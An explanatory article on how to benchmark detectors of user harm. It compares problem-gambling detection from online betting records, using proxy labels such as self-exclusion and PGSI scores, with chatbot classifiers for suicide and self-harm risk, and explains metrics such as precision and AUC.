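# How to benchmark detectors of user harm when true cases are rarely known: problem gambling and chatbot conversations

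## What a harm detector does and where its labels come from

Online gambling companies in much of Europe have to watch their customers for signs of harm. *Duty of care, data science, and gambling harm* (Marionneau, Ristolainen and Roukka, 2025) cites a count of at least 11 European countries with legal provisions or principles on this "duty of care". Operators often meet the duty with a detector, which is software that scores or flags people who seem to be in trouble. Companies that run AI chatbots have also built detectors, for users who may be suicidal or otherwise in danger. To compare detectors fairly, researchers need a benchmark, meaning a fixed dataset, task and scoring rule. To build one, they need people whose true state is already known, and such people are very hard to find in gambling.

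### From account data to a phone call

Online gambling operators record almost everything a customer does on their sites. These account data include a few sign-up details, every deposit and withdrawal, and the stake and result of each bet. Delfabbro, Parke and Catania (2023), in *Behavioural Tracking and Profiling Studies Involving Objective Data Derived from Online Operators*, reviewed 58 publications that use such records (Catania worked for an operator, Kindred Group) and sorted the warning signs that researchers have tried. Many are simple amounts, such as days active, hours played, net loss and bets per hour. Others are sequences of actions, such as topping up the account several times in one session, or asking to withdraw winnings and then cancelling. The list also includes night-time play and removing one's own spending limit. The records don't cover what the customer does elsewhere.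 Deng, Lesch and Clark (2019), in *Applying Data Science to Behavioural Analysis of Online Gambling*, point out that the data typically come from one operator, so a heavy gambler who spreads bets over five sites may look moderate on each.

A developer usually summarizes each customer's history as a set of numbers, such as totals and averages over a month or more. The developer then takes customers already labeled as cases or non-cases and fits a statistical model to separate the two groups. A common choice is a random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees. The fitted model gives any new customer a score, say 0.83, for how closely that customer resembles the cases. Some detectors use fixed rules instead. For example, McAuliffe and colleagues rated sports bettors from 0 to 3 on each of nine categories of warning sign. Delfabbro and colleagues, who describe this study in their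 review, call its cut-offs arbitrary.

Somebody has to pick a threshold before a detector's score can be used to flag users. Fewer than 1% of the bettors in McAuliffe's two samples ever crossed any of the risk thresholds, and Marionneau and colleagues suspect the thresholds were too high or the signs were badly chosen. A lower threshold would flag more people in trouble, but also more people who are fine.

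British rules illustrate what happens after a detector flags a gambler. Under the Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2022), whose current version took effect in October 2023, operators must monitor seven types of indicator: spend, patterns of spend, time, gambling behaviour, contact that the customer starts, use of protection tools, and account indicators such as failed deposits. The response must match the number and strength of the indicators. It ranges from a pop-up or email about setting a limit, through a phone call, a demand that the customer set a spending limit, and a limit or time-out that the operator imposes, to ending the business relationship. Strong indicators must trigger automated action, which staff then review manually and the customer may contest.

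Swedish operators describe a similar system of risk levels. Lakew and Lindner (2025), in *What do they say they are doing?*, read the plans that 52 licensed operators sent to their regulator in 2020. Most operators sorted customers into three or four risk levels, and some passed customers between teams with green, yellow and red tags. Deposits above 10,000 kronor a month were one trigger for contact. The plans record only what operators promised to do, and several let customers exceed a limit if they simply said they could afford it. A detector like this has a threshold for each risk level and different error rates at each threshold, so anyone who tests it has to choose which level counts as "detected".

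### Why a label is not the truth

A label is the recorded classification, case or not a case, that a developer trains or tests a detector on. Ground truth is whether the person is actually in the state the detector should find. Deng and colleagues call the outside verification of who has a gambling problem "a basic obstacle", because nobody holds clinical diagnoses for a very large set of customers. Researchers instead use proxy labels, which are observable events or answers that tend to go with the problem.

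Using self-blocking as the label for harm can misclassify customers, as in this invented example. Anna has no gambling problem but blocks her own account after an argument about a late payout. Ben is losing his rent money but tells no one and never uses a protection tool. Anna would be labelled a case and Ben would not. A detector that reproduced these labels perfectly would be wrong about both of them, yet it would get a perfect score on a test that used the same labels.

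The easiest proxies for harm to obtain are actions the customer takes, such as closing an account or self-excluding, which means asking to be blocked from gambling for a set period. Researchers often use both because operators record them with a date, although many people with gambling problems never self-exclude.

Other labels come from dealings between customers and staff. Researchers using data from the European betting company bwin combined account closures, complaints and requests for higher spending limits into one "red flag" label. A phone call from a safer-gambling team, or a limit imposed by staff, can also serve as a label. Such labels partly reflect the operator's judgement about which customers to worry about.

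Researchers can also ask users directly. Some bwin customers answered a three-question screen on the company's website, which Deng and colleagues consider perhaps the most definitive of these procedures. However, only 2.2% of users completed it, and nobody knows how well they represented the rest. Only 6 of the 58 publications that Delfabbro and colleagues reviewed included an independent self-report measure of problem gambling.

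The usual questionnaire is the Problem Gambling Severity Index, or PGSI. As the Gambling Commission's *Gambling Survey for Great Britain* uses it, people who gambled in the past 12 months report how often they have:

- bet more than they could really afford to lose
- needed larger amounts of money for the same excitement
- gone back to try to win back losses
- borrowed money or sold something to gamble
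- felt they might have a problem
- had health problems from gambling, including stress and anxiety
- heard criticism of their betting, or been told they have a problem
- had financial problems from it, for themselves or their household
- felt guilty about it

"Never" scores 0, "sometimes" 1, "most of the time" 2 and "almost always" 3, so totals run from 0 to 27. A total of 1 or 2 means low risk, 3 to 7 moderate risk, and 8 or more problem gambling. The results can seem odd because every question carries equal weight, a feature highlighted in a technical report for the charity GambleAware (2022). Somebody who almost always bets more than they can afford and almost always borrows to do it, but answers "never" to everything else, scores 6 and is classed as moderate risk, while answering "sometimes" to eight questions gives a score of 8, which is classed as problem gambling.

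A PGSI score comes from a person's own answers, not a clinician's examination, so a score of 8 is not a diagnosis. Ireland's gambling regulator notes in GRAI's *Problem Gambling Severity Index* that the questionnaire was developed for the general population, not for clinical use, and Britain's regulator, the Gambling Commission, has called the index a proxy measure of harm. The answers also depend on how the survey is conducted. SBC News (2026) reported that, for 2024, the official health survey for England put problem gambling at about 1% of adults, while the Gambling Commission's own survey, using the same index, put it at 2.7% for Great Britain. The Commission attributes much of the gap between online and face-to-face surveys to people giving lower answers in front of an interviewer. Its 2025 survey found that 4.0% of past-year gamblers, and 2.4% of all adults, scored 8 or more.

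Clinical diagnosis should be the most accurate label, but account-data research mostly lacks it. Deng and colleagues mention a study that distinguished pathological gamblers from healthy controls with 77% accuracy, but it used personality scores and no betting records. Clinics also see only the people who come to them. In the British survey for 2025, 47.3% of those scoring 8 or more had sought any support for their gambling, including from food banks and relationship counselling. A case list drawn from treatment records would therefore leave out more than half of this group.

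### Counting a detector's errors

Suppose an operator has 1,000 customers and, unrealistically, somebody knows exactly which 100 of them are in trouble. The base rate, the share of true cases, is 10%. A detector flags 160 customers.

| | Really a case | Not a case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 90 | 160 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 810 | 840 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, also called recall or hit rate, is the share of true cases that the detector flags (70 of 100, or 70%). Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag (810 of 900, or 90%). Precision is the share of flagged people who are true cases (70 of 160, or about 44%). Staff who phoned everyone on the list would reach more people without a problem than with one, even though the sensitivity and specificity look good. Precision would be even lower if true cases were rarer.

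Accuracy is the share of all customers whom the detector classifies correctly, which here is 880 of 1,000, or 88%. A detector that never flags anybody would miss all 100 cases but classify all 900 non-cases correctly, giving it a higher accuracy of 90%.

Deng and colleagues describe a published study with the same problem. In it, Philander tried to distinguish 176 bwin customers who had closed their accounts over gambling problems from 354 who had closed them without giving that reason. His best model was 66% to 67% accurate on customers it had not seen in training. A model that flagged nobody would have done about as well, because 354 of the 530 customers (67%) were in the second group.

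A different measure, the area under the curve (AUC), revealed the weakness. It uses no threshold and measures how often a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. The 1,000 invented customers form 90,000 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.8 would mean that the case scores higher in 72,000 of them. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Philander's model scored between 0.50 and 0.55. Auer and Griffiths trained two models on casino customers' account data to predict self-reported problem gambling and got 0.73 and 0.67, according to *Use of artificial intelligence within the gambling field*, a 2026 plan for a review of the research. AUC doesn't measure how many false alarms staff will have to handle, since that depends on the threshold and the base rate.

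All of these figures assume that we know who is really a case. In practice, studies use labels instead, so a published sensitivity of 70% means that the detector flagged 70% of the people who had self-excluded, who had scored 8 or more, or whom staff had phoned, depending on the label used.

### What the existing models disclose

The choice of label therefore matters a good deal. Marionneau and colleagues searched for models published or promoted between 2015 and early 2025, and found 31 academic studies and 11 commercial products. Of the 22 studies for which they counted a predicted outcome, 12 used survey answers, mostly the PGSI, and five predicted self-exclusion, though the review's summary table counts four. Ten of the 31 studies grouped customers by similarity of behaviour, which requires no label, and the researchers then decided which group looked harmful. Four studies made their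 data available to others.

Outsiders know least about the commercial detectors, which are the ones used on customers. Six of the 11 products were in-house systems at operators such as Entain and Kindred, and five came from outside suppliers. Most of their public descriptions mention only that they predict some "risk level or profile". One supplier, Databricks, published sample code. Another, Xuvi, advertised that clients could adjust the outcome to whatever they wished to treat as problematic, so two operators with the same product might be detecting different things. The reviewers could not assess any of the products systematically. They suggest that the academic literature is a good proxy for commercial practice because some suppliers cite it, but this seems doubtful, since they also report that most of the commercial models were not based on the research they reviewed.

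### The chatbot counterpart

A chatbot company has a similar job, but it works from what people wrote. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, runs a suicide and self-harm classifier, a small AI model that scans conversations as they happen and triggers a banner with helplines. Depending on the system, a detector may flag one message, a whole conversation or a user.

OpenAI goes further for adults who opt in. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how automated systems flag conversations in which a user may be talking about self-harm in a seriously worrying way, and ChatGPT warns the user that it may alert a friend or relative whom the user has named. A small trained team then reviews the case. If the reviewers agree, the contact gets a short notice without any chat details. OpenAI concedes that a notice "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing".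 Its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) also acknowledges that a related safeguard failed to block some content it should have blocked, usually because the classifier underestimated the severity, and says that the company was adjusting the thresholds.

A flag from these systems does not always mean that the user is at risk. Anthropic's classifier also responds to fiction about suicide, and Anthropic's protocol on suicidal ideation covers people who ask how to help someone else. This is sensible for a helpline banner, because showing one unnecessarily does little harm. But if a benchmark's label means "this user is at risk", flagging a novelist's conversation counts as a false alarm and lowers the classifier's score, even though its developers intended it to respond to fiction.

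Most published results are about how well the chatbot answers, rather than how well the classifier detects risk. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with clear risk and in 86% of longer scenarios. The company wrote the single messages itself and labelled them as clearly concerning, benign or ambiguous before the test began. It gives no sensitivity or precision for the classifier alongside these results.

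Real conversations come without such categories, but unlike a list of deposits, they contain the person's own words. A trained reader can often say whether a message expresses a wish to die. However, the reader may have no better way of checking whether the writer is in danger than a betting company has with Ben. Does the shortage of trustworthy labels in gambling also undermine benchmarks for chatbot conversations, or do the words themselves partly make up for it?

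## Deciding what counts as a case

Whether a user's own words can make up for missing labels depends on what the detector is supposed to find. The benchmark's designers have to choose that target before collecting labels, and there are several reasonable choices.

### Five possible targets

Ben, the invented gambler, is losing his rent money and tells nobody. A detector of present harm should flag him, because his rent is going unpaid. He doesn't want help and has never told the operator that anything is wrong, so a detector of people who want help, or who say they are in trouble, should not flag him. A detector of future harm would have to forecast whether he'll be in worse trouble in six months. Nobody could score a detector of gambling disorder on him without first arranging a clinical assessment, the only way to establish whether he has it.

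Psychologists would call this a question of construct validity, meaning how well a test score reflects what the test is supposed to measure. The idea comes from fields such as personality testing, where nobody can check the thing being measured directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Of the benchmark papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, which leaves about 41% of papers with a definition that was both stated and widely agreed. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity.

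The review covers papers from six academic conferences, so it provides little evidence about the tests that AI companies write for themselves. Its advice still applies to harm detectors. Benchmark designers should write down a precise definition of the harm, state what it excludes, and measure each part separately if the harm has several.

### What the PGSI cut-off and time window do

Researchers who use the PGSI define a case by a cut-off score and a time window. The usual cut-off for problem gambling is 8, but some researchers use 5, which includes the upper part of the moderate-risk band. If a detector flags someone who scores 6, the flag is a false alarm with a cut-off of 8 but a correct detection with a cut-off of 5.

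Here is an invented operator with 1,000 customers, all of whom have answered the questionnaire. Its detector flags 60 of them.

| PGSI score | Customers | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 40 | 28 |
| 5 to 7 | 35 | 14 |
| 4 or less | 925 | 18 |
| Total | 1,000 | 60 |

If a case means a score of 8 or more, the detector's sensitivity is 70% (28 of 40) and its precision is 47% (28 of 60). If a case means 5 or more, sensitivity falls to 56% (42 of 75) and precision rises to 70% (42 of 60). The detector flags the same 60 people under both definitions. A supplier could advertise whichever pair of figures looked better, and a buyer couldn't compare two products without knowing the cut-off used for each.

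The time window also matters, because the PGSI covers the past 12 months. Suppose Carla lost heavily in January, stopped gambling in March and fills in the questionnaire in December. She correctly scores 10. If the researcher matches her answers with her betting records from the autumn, which are empty, the detector's failure to flag her will count as a miss. The reverse can happen to a customer who lost control of his betting three weeks ago. He may answer "sometimes" to six questions, since three weeks is a small part of a year, and score 6.

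The PGSI total also combines questions about behaviour, such as trying to win back losses, with questions about consequences, such as health or money problems, so two people who both score 8 may have little in common. A benchmark could follow Bean and colleagues' advice to measure parts separately and report how many of the customers with financial problems a detector finds.

### People, weeks and messages

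A chatbot company has to define a case and also decide whether to count users, conversations or single messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how common three kinds of trouble are, including psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania (a state of abnormally high mood and energy). It gives each estimate both as a share of the users active in a given week and as a share of messages.

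| Possible signs of | Weekly users | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or planning | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is at least 1.2 million people. Adding up the three rows would count the users who show signs of more than one kind of trouble more than once.

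The two suicide figures use different definitions. The user figure covers conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". The message figure covers explicit *or implicit* indicators of suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide, with or without a plan) or intent. Somebody who hints at not wanting to wake up tomorrow could add to the message count without appearing in the user count.

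Suppose that 10,000 users send 100 messages each in a week (an invented average). OpenAI's percentages would then give 15 users and 500 messages. Many of those messages may have come from people outside the 15, so the 15 did not necessarily send about 33 each. For psychosis and mania, OpenAI uses the same description for both units, so it makes more sense to divide the 100 messages by the 7 users, which gives about 14 each.

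Definitions also lose qualifiers when other people report them. The technology newsletter Platformer reported in *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* that 0.15% of users "express suicidal intent". OpenAI's wording is weaker, referring to indicators of *potential* planning or intent.

A weekly figure is also hard to compare with a yearly one such as the PGSI. If the same people made up OpenAI's 0.15% every week, the yearly share would also be 0.15%. If they were all new people each week, it would be 7.8% (52 times 0.15%), assuming the user base stayed the same. OpenAI doesn't say where in this range the yearly share falls, so nobody can tell whether suicidal planning among ChatGPT users is rarer over a year than problem gambling among British adults, at 2.4%.

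OpenAI says all of these figures are initial estimates that may change materially as its definitions and methods develop. It also accepts some false alarms to catch enough real cases, so the percentages need correcting for the detector's errors before being read as numbers of people.

### Why reply tests don't measure detection

The same announcement contains much larger percentages that are easy to mistake for detection rates. OpenAI tested two versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations on each topic, and an automated grader checked whether the replies followed the company's guidelines. On mental health conversations, the updated version scored 92% and the previous one 27%. The scores were 91% and 77% on suicide and self-harm, and 97% and 50% on emotional reliance.

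These are reply tests, in which the unit is the chatbot's reply and the label describes how the chatbot behaved. The main metric in OpenAI's technical document on the update is "not_unsafe", meaning that the model produced nothing the relevant policy forbids. A chatbot that added a helpline number and a kind sentence to every reply might do quite well on the suicide test without distinguishing one user from another. A chatbot could also recognize a crisis and then handle it badly. The standard for a good reply is itself open to dispute, since OpenAI's clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

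The choice of conversations also rules out a detection rate. Every conversation in these sets is sensitive, so there are no ordinary conversations on which a detector could raise a false alarm, and specificity can't be calculated. OpenAI also picked examples that were likely to produce bad replies. In its later document on GPT-5.1, OpenAI separates measurements on live conversations, which it uses to track how common a risk is, from offline tests, which it uses to see how the model handles something close to the worst case.

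Most independent tests have used simulated users. In August 2026 the AI research group Transluce published an evaluation in which 157 simulated users, many of them written as difficult edge cases, talked to 77 variants of AI models. Automated judges scored more than 50,000 conversations for 14 behaviours, such as helping the user to reach human support. The researchers knew each user's state because they wrote it into the character. This makes the test very useful for comparing replies, but it doesn't measure whether a system would have identified these users among others. A designer could add simulated users who are fine and test whether a detector separates the two groups, but this would give a detection rate only for simulated users.

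### What a reader can settle from the text

Gambling and chatbot data differ most in what the records can contain. A bet consists of a stake, a time and a result. A long run of bets can be evidence that the bettor is in trouble, but nobody announces their state of mind by placing one. A chatbot user can simply write it down. (Gambling operators do hold some text, such as emails to customer service, but most of their account data are bets and payments.)

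If the target is a statement of suicidal intent, the evidence for the label is in the message, so readers with a clear written definition can check it and argue about hard cases without knowing who the user is. Labelling a person as in danger requires a judgment about someone the readers have never met. In 2025, OpenAI gave the example of a user who hasn't slept for two nights and enthusiastically tells the chatbot that they're invincible and can drive around the clock. That user could die within days, even though the message expresses no distress.

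An invented conversation shows how much the label can change. In the first of four messages, Dana asks a chatbot for help with a short story in which a laid-off printer writes a goodbye letter to his sister before ending his life. In the second, she mentions that she lost her own job at a print shop in March. In the third, she says she has barely slept for weeks and can't see the point of next month. In the fourth, she asks who might take in an old dog at short notice.

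| Definition of a case | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The user states that she intends to die | Not a case | Only her character does |
| The text contains explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts | Case | The remark about next month, and perhaps the dog |
| The user asks for help with her distress | Not a case | She asks about a story and a dog |
| The user is in danger | Unknown | The text is compatible with both answers |

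A detector that flags Dana is correct if implicit signs count, and wrong if the definition requires a stated intention or a request for help. If the definition requires that she actually be in danger, nobody can tell from the transcript whether the flag is right. Dana may be writing fiction about a bad spring while she moves to a flat that doesn't allow pets, or she may be planning to die. She could have typed the same four messages in either case, and the company usually couldn't find out which was true.

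The short story is a realistic complication. Transluce found that recent models will still help with creative writing when the details suggest it may be about the user's own suicide, and it treats this as a grey area.

So the words of a conversation do make up for the shortage of labels when the target is an explicit statement. They help less with implicit signs, which readers have to judge, and they can't settle who is in danger. Bean and colleagues similarly consider GSM8K, a well-known set of school maths problems, generally valid as a test of grade-school maths, but want more clarity when people treat the score as a measure of logical reasoning. A benchmark of suicidal statements could likewise be a valid test of whether a detector finds such statements, but it would be wrong to call it a benchmark of suicide risk.

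The companies' own descriptions fall on both sides of this distinction. In its protocol, Anthropic refers to "expressions" of suicidal ideation and self-harm, and says that Claude is not intended to provide diagnoses. Google describes a more ambitious target in *An update on our mental health work*, where it says it has trained its Gemini model to help spot conversations that might point to an acute mental health problem in the user. That is a heavily hedged claim about the person.

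OpenAI and Anthropic use "mental health" for different conditions, so their scores in that category aren't directly comparable. In its GPT-5.1 document, OpenAI uses the term for signs of isolated delusions, psychosis or mania, and it tests suicide and self-harm separately. The "mental health" section of a June 2026 Anthropic system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) covers only suicide, self-harm and disordered eating.

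According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company applies stricter thresholds in areas such as eating disorders and emotional reliance when it knows or predicts that a user is under 18. Two identical conversations can therefore call for different treatment if the company predicts different ages for the users, so a benchmark that adopted these rules would need to include the user's age in each test item.

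### Risk that builds up over several conversations

If Dana had spread her four messages over a week and started a new conversation for each, the question about the dog would appear by itself, and almost any reader would label it harmless.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes this problem and a partial remedy. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier conversations that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. ChatGPT can use these notes if a serious concern comes up later. OpenAI keeps them only for a limited time, and asked mental health experts when to create them and how far back they should reach. Choosing how far back to look is the same sort of decision as the PGSI's choice of 12 months, since a sign of distress outside the window does not count.

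The published results are again mostly about replies. In long single conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, the corresponding gains were 39% and 52%. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying scores, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The company interprets the result for long conversations as a sign that the model was more likely to recognize when earlier messages changed the meaning of a later one. That is plausible, because the later request may look harmless without the history, but a model that had become more cautious overall would also improve. OpenAI also checked for side effects in everyday chats and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies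 with and without the summaries.

OpenAI also graded the summaries, which averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy over more than 4,000 evaluations. If the system never wrote a summary about Dana's Monday conversation, there was nothing to grade, so the miss would not lower the average.

The later tests for GPT-6 Astra focus on the same difficulty. They use conversations about self-harm and violence in which usually no single message reveals the user's intent, and OpenAI runs the tests with and without safety signals from other conversations. The company reports significant gains, but only in the safety of the responses.

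Labellers and detectors in a benchmark therefore need the same history. Labellers who see only Dana's Friday conversation might mark the dog question as harmless, while a detector with access to the whole week flags it. The benchmark would then record a false alarm and rank this detector below one without access to Monday's conversation.

### Labels made from the bets themselves

Gambling researchers rarely have a remark like Dana's about next month, so some look for cases in betting patterns. The simplest method is a spending threshold. Suppose a researcher labels as a case everyone who lost more than £500 in a month, and 100 of 1,000 customers did. A detector that has monthly losses among its inputs can find all 100 and nobody else by applying the same threshold, which gives it a sensitivity and precision of 100%. But suppose 70 customers are really being harmed, and only 30 of them lost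 more than £500. The detector's true sensitivity is then 43% (30 of 70) and its true precision is 30% (30 of 100).

A subtler version is to let a clustering algorithm sort players into groups with similar behaviour and then decide which group has the problem. *Unmasking Risky Habits* (Sándor and Bakó, 2024) did this with bets from 2012 and 2013 on Satoshidice, a dice game played with bitcoin, whose transactions are public. The study took each player's first ten days in a sample and clustered the players into two groups by their betting in days 4 to 10, using measures such as number of bets, days active and bet size. The typical player in the "intensive" group placed between 62 and 303 bets in that week, depending on the sample, against 6 to 9 in the casual group. Sándor and Bakó treated the intensive group as the problem gamblers and trained models to predict, from days 1 to 3 alone, who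 would end up in that group.

The best models predicted the labels fairly well. They scored between 0.58 and 0.74 on a measure that combines precision and sensitivity over all thresholds, where guessing would score about 0.06 to 0.17. However, the inputs were largely the same measures that had produced the labels, taken a few days earlier. The models had learned that people who bet a lot in their first three days tend to keep betting a lot in the following week. An operator might want this forecast, but it predicts only heavy betting.

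Nothing in the data links heavy betting on this site to harm. Based on the study's figures for losses and the price of bitcoin at the time, the median member of the intensive group lost between about $2 and $36 over the week. Some players lost far more, and a few may have been in serious trouble. But the algorithm would have produced an intensive group even if no player had been harmed, because it was designed to divide players into groups and some people always bet more than others. Sándor and Bakó acknowledge that they had no follow-up to check whether these players were problem gamblers.

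Chatbot benchmarks can become circular in the same way. If one language model labels conversations using a written list of warning signs, and a developer trains a detector on the same list, a high score shows that the two systems agree about the list. Both could still miss harm that the list doesn't cover, as in the case of the sleepless driver.

Sándor and Bakó tried clusters to avoid a bias in labels based on self-exclusion or account closure, which over-represent gamblers who already know they have a problem. That was a good reason, but to find out whether heavy bettors are in trouble, a researcher needs some fact about them that isn't in their betting records.

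## Using self-exclusion and other actions as labels

One possible label is whether the customer has self-excluded. A self-exclusion request isn't a bet, so predicting it from betting is less circular than predicting heavy betting from heavy betting. It is also easy to collect. Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2024), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Algorithms to Predict Self-Reported Problem Gambling*, explain that getting customers to answer a questionnaire takes substantial effort, whereas operators always record self-exclusions. *The Efficacy of Voluntary Self-Exclusions in Reducing Gambling* cites a count in which 96% of the 50 most advertised operators offered self-exclusion.

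More studies have used questionnaires, going by the figures from Marionneau and colleagues. But self-exclusion is the natural choice for a researcher who has an operator's files and cannot contact the customers.

### From bwin's account closures to six countries

Much of the early research used records from bwin. *Using machine learning to predict self-exclusion status in online gamblers* (Finkenwirth, MacDonald and colleagues, 2020) summarizes it. One dataset covers two years of records for 48,114 people who opened accounts in February 2005. Xuan and Shaffer found that customers who closed their accounts because of gambling problems placed bigger bets and lost more in the days before closing them. Gray and colleagues compared 2,042 customers who had raised a red flag, such as asking to close or reopen an account, with 2,014 who had not. The number of betting days and the number of bets per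 day distinguished the two groups better than measures of money did.

Later researchers used self-exclusion instead of closures as the label. Percy and colleagues separated 176 self-excluders from 669 other customers of sites that ran on GTECH's gambling software, with an AUC of 0.79. Haeusler got an AUC of 0.72 from payment data such as deposits and withdrawals.

Finkenwirth and colleagues had far more data, covering 30,902 customers and more than 575 million bets over a year from October 2014. The data came from the casino pages of PlayNow, a website owned by the Canadian province of British Columbia. After dropping customers with fewer than 200 bets, the researchers had 2,157 with a self-exclusion on record and 17,526 without. A random forest given 20 totals, averages and variances for each customer distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.75. When the researchers reduced the inputs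 to six, the most useful was how much a customer's total stake varied between sessions. This variation may reflect attempts to win back losses, or just larger stakes in the days after payday.

At the threshold the researchers chose, sensitivity was 69% and specificity 65%. The model would therefore flag about 1,490 self-excluders and 6,130 other customers, so four out of five flagged customers would have no self-exclusion on record.

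The label in this study also showed only that a customer had enrolled in self-exclusion at some point, not when. The self-exclusion could have expired before the year began or started halfway through it, so some of the betting used to predict it may have come afterward. The model therefore recognizes people who have self-excluded at some time rather than warning that somebody is about to.

*Predicting self-exclusion among online gamblers* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2022) measured customers' play before they self-excluded. The study summarized 30 days of play for each of 25,720 customers of three European operators, across six countries, who had gambled on at least three days in December 2020. It then recorded who self-excluded in January, which only 414 customers (1.6%) did. Customers were more likely to self-exclude if they had changed their limits or self-excluded before, used several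 payment methods, deposited several times per session or played several types of game. Adding the amounts customers bet, lost or deposited to a model that already included these behaviours improved it only in Sweden.

The researchers trained models on data from five countries and tested them on the sixth to see whether the patterns carry over. These are the results for AdaBoost, one of five methods they tried, which combines many small decision trees.

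| Test country | Operator | Customers | Later self-excluded | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1 | 7,526 | 141 (1.9%) | 0.787 |
| Germany | 1 | 10,822 | 118 (1.1%) | 0.759 |
| Slovenia | 1 | 1,532 | 30 (2.0%) | 0.755 |
| Poland | 1 | 4,140 | 46 (1.1%) | 0.734 |
| Sweden | 3 | 877 | 30 (3.4%) | 0.696 |
| Spain | 2 | 787 | 49 (6.2%) | 0.668 |

The model for Austria was trained on data from the same operator's customers in three other countries. Only the tests in Sweden and Spain used operators that were not in the training data, and they produced the two lowest scores. Those two operators also rely more on casino games, and the samples are small, so the change of operator may not fully explain the low scores.

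Self-exclusion was nearly six times as common in the Spanish data as in the German data. Hopfgartner and colleagues acknowledge that operators may differ in how they advertise the option. If so, an operator could increase the number of labelled cases by moving the self-exclusion button to a more prominent page, even if no more players were harmed.

The studies also differ in what they count as self-exclusion. In British Columbia it lasted at least six months, while the six-country study included breaks as short as 24 hours. People also choose different periods within a single scheme. *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling*, a survey of Swedish gamblers, found that 21% of those who had used the national self-exclusion service reported a one-month block and 24% a twelve-month one.

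### Who self-excludes, and why

Griffiths and Auer (2016), in *Should Voluntary “Self-Exclusion” by Gamblers be used as a Proxy Measure*, compare this use of the label to treating a seat belt as a sign of reckless driving. They point out that customers self-exclude for reasons unrelated to gambling problems, often irritation with the operator. Anna, who blocked her account after an argument about a late payout, is an example. They also argue that problem gamblers who self-exclude are already changing their behaviour, so the people an operator most needs to find are those who haven't got that far, like Ben. (Auer works for Neccton, which makes a player-tracking tool, and the paper recommends personalized feedback to gamblers instead.)

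The six-country results give the seat-belt comparison some support. Of the customers who had self-excluded in the previous 30 days, about 13% did so again in January, compared with 1.5% of other customers. A detector trained on this label will tend to flag people who already use protection tools. But self-exclusion was also among the leading predictors in the 2024 study by Hopfgartner and colleagues, which used PGSI answers as its label, so evidently it is not only careful people who use the tools.

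Griffiths and Auer go too far in claiming that most self-excluders have no gambling problem. One study they cite, of three Swiss casinos, classed 29% of self-excluders as pathological gamblers and another 33% as problem gamblers, a majority in total. They also cite Hayer and Meyer for a figure of 21.2%, but Finkenwirth and colleagues cite the same pair for 76% among online self-excluders, so the two papers can't be reporting the same measurement. In British Columbia's programme, 74% of 269 participants scored as problem gamblers on the PGSI. *Qualitative Experience of Self-Exclusion Programs*, a review of interview research, found that the most important motive self-excluders gave was seeing themselves as problem gamblers.

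Catania and Griffiths (2021), in *Understanding Online Voluntary Self-Exclusion in Gambling*, looked instead at what people had done before they excluded themselves. They studied 7,732 British customers of Unibet, a site run by Catania's employer, who chose a six-month self-exclusion between January 2017 and May 2018. Of these, 19% did so within a day of starting to gamble there, and about half did so within a week (50.4% in the paper's text, 48.5% going by its group sizes). The comparison group was 141 customers whose accounts Unibet closed permanently after they told its staff that they were addicted.

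| Group | Customers | Mean total spending |
|---|---|---|
| Self-excluded on the first day | 1,481 | £201 |
| In the first week | 2,271 | £306 |
| In the first month | 1,499 | £362 |
| In the first three months | 1,274 | £846 |
| After three months | 1,207 | £593 |
| Declared an addiction | 141 | £2,584 |

The self-excluders had spent £430 on average, and the customers who declared an addiction had spent six times as much. Catania and Griffiths conclude that self-exclusion is not a reliable proxy for problem gambling, because self-excluders differ too much from one another and from the comparison group.

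The gap in spending is weaker evidence than it looks, because the amounts are totals for a customer's whole time with Unibet and the paper doesn't report how long the 141 had been there. A few very large losses may also account for much of their average, since the standard deviation in that group was £9,303. Some customers who self-excluded on their first day may also have had a gambling problem. That group had already spent £201 each on average, and someone who loses £200 on a new site and blocks the account that evening may be relapsing after trouble elsewhere. Catania and Griffiths suggest that first-day customers acted out of annoyance, on impulse or to stop promotional emails, but acknowledge that their data can't verify these explanations.

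The French poker site Winamax asks customers for their reasons when they self-exclude. Luquiens, Vendryes and colleagues (2018), in *Description and assessment of trustability of motives for self-exclusion*, studied all 1,996 customers who gave a classifiable reason for their first self-exclusion between 2010 and 2016. They classed 1,453 of the reasons as related to addiction, such as poker costing too much or trouble staying in control, and the other 543 as commercial, such as disliking the software or the loyalty programme.

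The two groups' gambling looked similar, although the researchers had expected the first group to have gambled more intensely. Both had deposited a little over €700 on average in the month before, nearly three times the €248 that an earlier study found among problem gamblers on the same site. The best of four models barely distinguished the two groups' sessions (AUC 0.57). Of the 822 customers who self-excluded a second time, only 60% gave the same kind of reason as before.

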